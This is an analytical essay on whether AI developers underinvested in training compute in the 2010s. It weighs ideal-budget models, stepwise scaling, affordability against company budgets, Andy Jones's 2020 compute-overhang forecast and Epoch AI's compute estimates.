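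Fast growth does not by itself imply a large shortfall either. In this model, the gap equals g^(1/k), so its size depends heavily on k, which measures how quickly investors respond. Eightfold annual growth implies a gap of about 33,000 times if k is 0.2, 64 times if k is 0.5, and 8 times if k is 1. Nobody knows the right value for AI, or whether one value would fit the whole decade.

The ideal budget can also rise, say tenfold a year, as methods improve and markets open up. If investors anticipate each rise and match it, spending grows tenfold a year with no shortfall. If they only react to the gap, with k still at 0.2, spending grows as fast as the ideal only when the gap is 100,000-fold, and the gap then stays that size.

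| | Ideal budget | Growth at the start | Growth after five years | Gap at the start | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up | Fixed | 10 times a year | 2.3 times a year | 100,000 times | 69 times |
| Keeping pace | Rises tenfold a year | 10 times a year | 10 times a year | None | None |
| Trailing | Rises tenfold a year | 10 times a year | 10 times a year | 100,000 times | 100,000 times |

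All three fields start with the same growth rate. Growth later slows in the field that is catching up, where the logarithmic rate halves about every three and a half years. Such a slowdown is weak evidence that AI was catching up. Growth in AI spending did slow after 2017, but it would also have slowed in a field that was keeping pace if the ideal budget had begun to rise more slowly. Growth rates never distinguish the field that keeps pace from the one that trails.

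The return on the next dollar does distinguish the three fields. If it is inversely proportional to the budget, as in the earlier example, it equals the gap. After five years, the next dollar returns $69 in the field that is catching up, $1 in the field that is keeping pace and $100,000 in the field that is trailing. A developer who spends ten times as much as everyone else would lose money on the last part of that budget in the field that is keeping pace, but do very well in the other two. DeepMind did something like this with its Go programs, but outsiders can't tell whether the extra spending was profitable without a dollar value for the results.

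A field that is keeping pace spends more only when something has raised the ideal budget, whereas a field that is catching up spends more even if nothing has changed. At least one change did raise the ideal budget in AI, when researchers eased the limits on parallel training in 2016 and 2017. But if compute grew tenfold a year with no shortfall, the ideal budget must have risen 100,000-fold in five years. Chips improved only about 4.5-fold in that time at Epoch AI's rate. Even if the ideal budget rose in proportion to chip performance, better methods and new uses would have had to raise it another 22,000-fold.

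### Scaling in steps

A better defence of past investors is that they were right to approach the ideal budget gradually. If nobody knows whether a much larger training run will work, it makes sense to try a somewhat larger one and look at the result.

Suppose a developer is considering a $1 billion run that would produce $4 billion of benefits if it worked. It will work only if the current methods keep working through three successive tenfold increases in scale, and each increase has an even chance of breaking them. The chance of success is one in eight, so the expected benefit is $500 million, half the cost, and going straight to the $1 billion run would be a mistake. But the developer can make a $10 million run first, then a $100 million run, and stop as soon as the methods fail.

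| Run | Cost | Chance that the developer gets this far | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| Second | $100 million | 1/2 | $50 million |
| Third | $1 billion | 1/4 | $250 million |
| All three | | | $310 million |

The expected benefit is still $500 million, and the expected cost is now $310 million, so the project is worth starting. After the first run, the developer has made no mistake by spending only $10 million on something that may warrant $1 billion. An outsider would see spending grow tenfold at each step and could find no point at which the developer should have spent more, given what it knew.

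Epoch AI made this case in 2025 about present-day scaling, where the sums are far larger. The second phase of Colossus, a computing cluster built by the AI company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, so investors who overestimated the returns would lose a fortune. Epoch AI expects them instead to increase compute tenfold at a time and decide after each step whether to continue. By contrast, the best policy in GATE, an economic model, is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI considers dubious. An ideal budget calculated from assumed returns can therefore be far larger than a sensible investor would commit all at once.

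In Epoch AI's analysis, delays slow the process further. The time from planning a model to deploying it grows by about a year with each tenfold increase in scale, so investors wait longer each time to find out whether the last step paid off. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and $300 billion of computing hardware would require new chip factories that take four or five years.

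These delays hardly existed before 2020. Epoch AI describes lead times since 2010 as generally negligible, and puts them at close to zero for developers who rent less than $30 million of computing power. Almost every training run of the 2010s was within that limit. If a developer had needed six months to train a model, study it and prepare the next one, tenfold steps would have raised its spending a hundredfold a year, far faster than the six- to ninefold growth of the largest runs. Caution about returns could have justified small first steps, but it doesn't by itself explain why the steps took as long as they did. Technical obstacles account for part of that time, at least until 2016.

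Developers also took much larger steps when they chose to. Training compute rose about 80-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and about 200-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. OpenAI evidently did not think it had to check results after every tenfold increase, probably because a failed run cost little by later standards.

Scaling in steps is a good defense against the charge that investors misjudged the returns at the time, but a weaker one against a charge made in hindsight. If all three runs in the example had succeeded, a developer who knew this in advance would have skipped the first two, saving $110 million and the time they took.

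The defence is weakest when the concern is the return to society. If laboratories publish their results, all of them can learn from one laboratory's $10 million test whether the next step is worth taking, so each would rather let a competitor pay for the test. They may all be acting sensibly for themselves while the field runs fewer tests than it should.

### Garfinkel's reading of the compute data

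An investor who scales in steps has to judge what each step achieved, and Garfinkel read OpenAI's data as showing that people had been overestimating this. He added that such rapid growth was harder to sustain. If compute was a main driver of progress, progress should slow fairly soon unless something major changed, and people should be underwhelmed by how far it had come.

He considered this "something like the default" reading of the data. Besides the drug industry, he cited *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2018), which discusses agriculture and chip manufacturing in similarly pessimistic terms. If AI resembles those fields, its budgets may have grown because each advance cost more than the last. That is another reason to doubt that growth in spending shows high returns.

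The size of Garfinkel's correction depends on what people had believed. In an extreme case, someone might have assumed that training compute had followed Moore's law. They would have thought it rose about sevenfold (0.85 orders of magnitude) between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, when it actually rose 300,000-fold (5.5 orders of magnitude). The same progress had therefore taken about 6.5 times as many orders of magnitude as they had supposed, so each one had produced only about 15% as much progress as they had thought.

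Garfinkel was writing about returns on compute, and it takes a further assumption to get from there to returns per dollar. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending is worth the same amount, V. The next dollar then returns V / (budget × ln 10), which falls in inverse proportion to the budget. Setting this equal to one dollar gives

ideal budget = V / ln 10 ≈ 0.43 × V

Garfinkel's reading matters a great deal if AI spending was close to its ideal level, and much less if the shortfall was enormous. If V is $100 million, the ideal budget is about $43 million. If the correction cuts V to about $15 million, the ideal budget falls to about $7 million, and a field that had been spending $43 million would be spending far too much. But a field that had seemed to be spending 1/100,000 of its ideal budget would still be spending only about 1/15,000 of it.

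The calculation also assumes that every tenfold increase is worth the same, but the value may jump at certain thresholds. Garfinkel discussed the possibility that AI will be able to do much of what people can do once training compute reaches a level estimated from the human brain. Anyone relying on this would have to estimate the level without using past returns, show that developers could reach it before growth ran out, and show that reaching it would be nearly enough. He thought it very difficult to do all three convincingly. Even if someone did, OpenAI's data would only bring forward the date of reaching that level, perhaps from ten years away to five.

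GPT-3 is some evidence for smaller thresholds. Alexander quotes a commenter who pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The writer Gwern replied that scores on the test had not shown what GPT-3 would be able to do. A model scoring 0.90 was largely useless, he wrote, and nothing about a score of 0.80 showed that a model would be useful (lower scores are better). He added that OpenAI's researchers may have had faith in scaling but could not have said in 2015 at what size interesting behaviour would begin.

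If Gwern is right, the average return on past compute was a poor guide to the return on the next run, so low past returns did not show that a larger language model would be a bad investment. But this uncertainty also makes it harder to blame investors who declined to fund one.

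## The reply that growth started from a very small base

Someone who thinks AI was neglected can accept every growth rate measured for the 2010s and reply that fast growth is easy when spending starts near zero. AlexNet's developers used about $1,000 of graphics cards, so a tenfold increase would have cost them another $9,000. Google could not have raised its whole research budget tenfold in 2017, however promising the research. On this view, growth of six- to ninefold a year mostly reflects that low starting point. Judging whether spending was too low requires comparing it with what developers could afford and with what the returns justified, and the evidence on what they could afford is much better than the evidence on returns.

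### Training runs and company budgets

Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, reported research and development expenses of $16.625 billion for 2017, or about $46 million a day, in the annual report that Carey cites. If training AlphaGo Zero used up $1.5 million of hardware, it cost as much as Alphabet spent on research and development in 47 minutes. The $35 million that *Wired* reported for all the hardware equals about 18 hours of that spending.

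Andy Jones's July 2020 forum post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, has rougher figures for later years. He estimated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and about the same on capital investment. OpenAI was far smaller, and the closest known figure to a computing budget for it is the $500 million of cloud credits from Microsoft.

| Project | Cost estimate | Budget | Share |
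|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system, 2016 | $300,000 (hardware used up) | $16.6 billion (2017 research) | 0.002% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | $1.5 million (hardware used up) | $16.6 billion (2017 research) | 0.009% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | $35 million (hardware purchase) | $16.6 billion (2017 research) | 0.2% |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | $3.2 million (cloud price) | About $20 billion (yearly research) | 0.02% |
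| T5, whole project, 2019 | $10 million (cloud price) | About $20 billion (yearly research) | 0.05% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | $4.6 million (cloud price) | $500 million (cloud credits) | 0.9% |

The shares depend on whose budget is used in the third column. The head of a laboratory can't spend all of the parent company's money, and DeepMind's own budget was much smaller than Google's. The cost of a large run was already noticeable for OpenAI. Sevilla and colleagues point out that if OpenAI meant its credits to pay for many experiments, the budget for each might have been of the same order as the cost of the largest runs to date.

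In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen compared GPT-3's cost, which he put at about $5 million, with spending outside computing. He mocked the worry that AI researchers couldn't afford projects costing more than a ten-thousandth of the Manhattan Project. A model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would cost up to a hundredth of the Manhattan Project. He later wrote that an advance much greater than GPT-3 might take 10% of the money spent on a failed erectile dysfunction drug, or 0.1% of what it takes to run a failed European fusion reactor. He gave no figures for the drug or the reactor, so these comparisons are closer to jokes than to estimates. The Manhattan Project comparison is easier to check and is roughly right.

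### What affordability leaves open

None of this shows that a larger run would have been worth its price. Google's research budget for 2017 could have covered about 11,000 projects the size of AlphaGo Zero. The company could have multiplied the cost of any one of them by 100 without much trouble, but it couldn't have done this for all of them. If we judged underfunding only by comparing a project's cost with the company's wealth, we would count every small project as underfunded, including those that deserved less money.

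The drug comparison is also weak because patents protect the profits from a successful drug, which is why drug companies pay for candidates that fail. Andy Jones noted that trained models had no such protection, so if many companies built them, competition would push each company's profit towards zero. He doubted that this would matter soon, because there was so much human work for the models to take over. If it did matter, low spending could have made sense for each company but still been too low for society. The fusion comparison is weaker still, since a government's willingness to pay for a reactor that fails is no evidence that the reactor was a good investment.

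So the budget figures dispose of one excuse, that large companies didn't have the money. They leave the returns where they were.

### Carey's estimate of the room for growth

Carey's 2018 forecast of when the trend would become unaffordable also contains an estimate of how low spending still was. His calculation amounts to

years left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log₁₀(spending ceiling / current cost)

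Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run, and that costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His ceiling for a private company was $20 billion, 2,000 times as much. His ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of national output, roughly the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Government spending at that level would have kept the trend going for five or six years. If specialised chips made compute another thousand times cheaper, the trend might have lasted three or four years more, and he put the outer limit at about ten years.

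The same arithmetic also limits how high costs could have been at the start. At Carey's rates, costs would have risen between 4,500- and 32,000-fold in the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. To finish below $20 billion, they would have had to start below about $4.5 million at the lower rate, or $0.6 million at the higher one. Long, fast growth was possible only because spending began far below what a rich company could pay, so to this extent the growth record supports the small-base reply.

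But the ceiling measures wealth. Carey called his figures upper bounds and noted that the trend could end sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected. The trend did end sooner. Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive run of late 2021 cost $2.1 million, about a ten-thousandth of Carey's private ceiling. Even if the true cost was ten times that, the companies had not run out of money. Either larger runs were too difficult, or the companies didn't think the results would be worth it.

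### Jones's compute overhang

A compute overhang exists when much larger training runs are affordable and technically possible but nobody has done them. Andy Jones used a stronger definition, in which people have been able to build transformative AI for some time but haven't because nobody realised they could. When somebody does, the system is far more capable than anyone expected. In July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, he worried that this was the situation.

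He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour, and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. A model 100 times larger might cost $1 billion, or 1% of those companies' annual spending. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, a self-driving car company whose technology he thought was much further from the market. He predicted that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

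He also thought compute could be far cheaper than OpenAI's bill suggested. The $5 million estimate implied a price of about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, and gaming cards running at their full advertised speed would have brought that down to $25. He didn't expect anyone to reach the lower price, because if it were that easy, somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

The technical half of the case was weaker. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and according to the research on which OpenAI based its scaling, the trend should break down at around 10,000, less than three times as much. Andy Jones suspected he had misunderstood that result. A much larger run would also mean connecting hundreds of thousands of chips instead of hundreds, and he said he didn't know how serious a problem that was. By his figures, the chips for GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a project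 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales. He thought people could probably get around most of these obstacles, though for several of them he wasn't sure they could do it within months.

His argument has little bearing on the years before GPT-3, which he described as the first AI system with obvious, immediate and transformative economic value. If that is right, nobody in 2017 or 2018 had seen such a system, and a company that declined to spend $1 billion on language models then was not ignoring something obvious. The overhang could still have existed, but only in the sense that applies in hindsight.

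### How the forecast turned out

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 (March 2023) used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, Gemini Ultra (December 2023) about 159 times as much, and Meta's later Llama 3.1-405B about 121 times as much.

Epoch AI rates its compute estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as low-precision. It inferred Gemini Ultra's compute partly from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known compute. If the estimate is too high by just over a factor of 1.6, Gemini Ultra used less than 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. It's safer to say that training runs about 100 times larger than GPT-3's arrived during 2023 and 2024, three to four years after the forecast.

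Andy Jones had meant a much faster rise. He later took 18 months as the most that "measured in months" could cover, which gives a deadline of January 2022. A hundredfold rise in that time would have required compute to grow more than twentyfold a year. By early 2022, the trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting models had reached only 1 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute. Compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, close to the frontier's usual pace since 2018, so the compute record shows no sign of a sudden rush after GPT-3.

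Nine months after the post, Andy Jones called it "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. GPT-3 had affected him so strongly that he changed careers to work on AI safety, and he had wrongly assumed that others would react similarly. He still believed that companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but he had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled the money.

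His failed forecast doesn't show whether those people were wrong to hold back. Chips were also hard to get. Sevilla and colleagues cite a survey that found graphics cards selling in Germany and Austria at up to three times the recommended price in 2021, and a report that Nvidia struggled to supply the A100, one of its best chips at the time. A company that had decided in August 2020 to train a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 might well have missed the deadline anyway.

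### Whether companies believed in scaling

Branwen thought Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the hardware, money and people to follow GPT-3, and that the main obstacle was their disbelief in the scaling hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that simple neural networks develop more sophisticated abilities as developers give them more parameters, data and compute, without needing intricate new designs. He described Google Brain as too practical for expensive speculation, and likely to build a large model mainly if it could use it in something like Google Translate. DeepMind, in his account, expected to reach general intelligence by working out the parts of a brain one at a time. It would spend heavily on a method that had already solved a hard problem, as it did with AlphaZero, but it wouldn't risk the company on scale. OpenAI had less money and fewer staff and could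 not beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had good reason to bet on a different one.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, gave a similar account of the early years of deep learning. He said that the ideas already existed, but people lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

If this explanation is right, it is the best evidence that developers underinvested by the standards of the time. They had the money and the returns were available, but they held back because of a mistaken theory. However, people can be mistaken for good reasons, and it would be odd to expect a research director at Google in 2019 to have had more foresight than Branwen, who followed this research more closely than almost anyone outside the laboratories. Before GPT-3, he thought that language models such as T5 and Meena showed the gains from scale starting to tail off, and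 that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and performance still improved at the predicted rate.

Branwen was also judging from outside, by what the laboratories published and what their researchers said on Twitter. His explanation fits the years after 2020 less well. In a comment two years later under Andy Jones's post, he wrote that both laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020. Yet the largest models of early 2022 were only a few times larger than GPT-3. The laboratories believed in scale but did not yet have the clusters to act on it. His follow-up essay of May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, mentions big chip purchases by Google and Facebook that were not yet in use.

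In the follow-up essay, Branwen also predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. In his account, the popularity of OpenAI's ChatGPT panicked them into competing. Google merged its two laboratories and set them to work on a rival, Gemini. Google's training run that passed 100 times GPT-3's training compute therefore came after ChatGPT had shown that there was public demand, which nobody had evidence of in 2020. Companies may have held back at least as much because they lacked evidence of a market as because they doubted the method.

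### What spending after 2020 can show

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 and 1,500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Training costs have meanwhile risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The runs of the 2010s look tiny by comparison, which might suggest that they were far too small.

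Pricing Grok 4's training run on 2017 hardware shows what is wrong with that inference. A dollar of hardware then bought about 2 × 10^17 operations over its life, so the run would have used up about $2.5 billion of chips, or 15% of the research budget of Google's parent company. If the run took four months and the chips lasted two years, it would have used only a sixth of their life, so the developer would have had to buy $15 billion of chips. By Andy Jones's figures, Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2020 were around $500 million a quarter, and at that rate the order would have taken more than seven years to fill. Google made its own chips, but on a far smaller scale.

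Even with the chips, a developer in early 2017 would have had no transformer to train and no customers waiting. Cheaper hardware, better methods and a proven market all raise the ideal budget, and all of them came later. Later investors could also be spending too much. But unless nearly all the investment since 2017 was a mistake, their spending is still evidence against the idea that the largest runs of that year were close to the useful limit of scale.

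### An overhang from 2010 to 2018

Epoch AI has suggested that an overhang existed in the 2010s and ended well before GPT-3. On this account, experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small relative to the compute available. When developers discovered that deep learning improved with scale, they quickly scaled up training on small but fast-growing GPU clusters. Training runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI calls this one plausible story but says it is not confident in it.

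A threshold of 10^22 FLOP is plausible, because a run of that size was about the point at which a project outgrew the machines that a well-equipped group already had. At the speed Li assumed for GPT-3, one V100 would need about 11 years to perform that many operations, so finishing in a month would take around 136 of them. The large results of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs. Cost alone can't have been the barrier, since at 2017 prices the run would have used up only about $50,000 of hardware.

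AlphaGo Zero is an awkward case because it used 34 times that much compute in 2017, though its practice games could run on separate machines. A more serious difficulty is OpenAI's report that larger runs had limited value between 2014 and 2016. If so, leaving spare chips unused was not a mistake for part of this period, because there were few worthwhile ways to use them.

Branwen thought that GPT-3, in 2020, had used up the overhang within the small budgets of industrial computer-science research, while far larger sums remained untouched. Epoch AI gives a different date, but the two accounts are compatible because Branwen and Epoch AI compare training runs with different resources. Developers could exhaust their existing clusters in 2018 and their usual research budgets in 2020, and still be spending a tiny fraction of what their companies could afford.

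### Other explanations for the slowdown

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed four possible causes of slower growth among large-scale models and said that, with so few models, the slowdown might be noise. Epoch AI's larger dataset has since made noise a less likely explanation, and its range for the date of the slowdown ends in August 2019.

The global chip shortage, one of the four possible causes, ran from 2020 to 2022, so it can't have caused a break that had happened by August 2019, though it may have kept growth slow afterwards.

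An explanation based on infrastructure fits the date much better. Splitting a very large network across many chips often takes a dedicated engineering team. Epoch AI attributes the slowdown in growth to much the same cause. This is mixed evidence on underinvestment, because the difficulty was real, but companies could have hired more engineers and built clusters earlier if they had thought the results would justify it.

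Sevilla and colleagues also suggest that budgets were reaching a cap, since each further multiplication of compute costs more than the last. Any cap at Google must have been one that managers set for a laboratory or a project, because the company could have paid for more. AlphaGo Zero took between 0.009% and 0.2% of a year's research spending. Such a cap would be expected if AI was being neglected, but a careful manager would also set one if the next run looked like poor value.

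The last possibility is that companies kept their largest models secret. This would explain the apparent slowdown in 2018 only if they began hiding more of their largest runs around then. Outsiders can't rule this out, and if it happened, the real slowdown was smaller than it appeared.

### The jump in budgets in 2015 and 2016

The best evidence that earlier budgets were low by choice comes from comparing AI projects with each other. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the appearance of large-scale models to "a drastic departure in funding", and in Epoch AI's cost estimates the new projects of October 2015 started at about 900 times the trend for all systems. Neither companies' wealth nor chip prices had changed by a factor of 900. This comparison is stronger than the ones with drugs or the Manhattan Project because it is between AI projects from the same months.

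It is less clear that the earlier restraint was a mistake. The jump began with AlphaGo, and Go programs were the largest training runs of the next two years. The technical limits on parallel training mattered least for games. If money had been the only constraint, budgets for image and language research would probably have jumped by as much at the same time, and mostly they didn't. This suggests that the limits on parallel training were holding other projects back.

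Translation is a better candidate for underinvestment than Go. The developers of Google's translation system found a way to do a very large training run in 2016, when the limits on parallel training were only beginning to ease. Google already offered the service around the world, so even a small further improvement could have been worth more than the $300,000 of hardware that the run used up.
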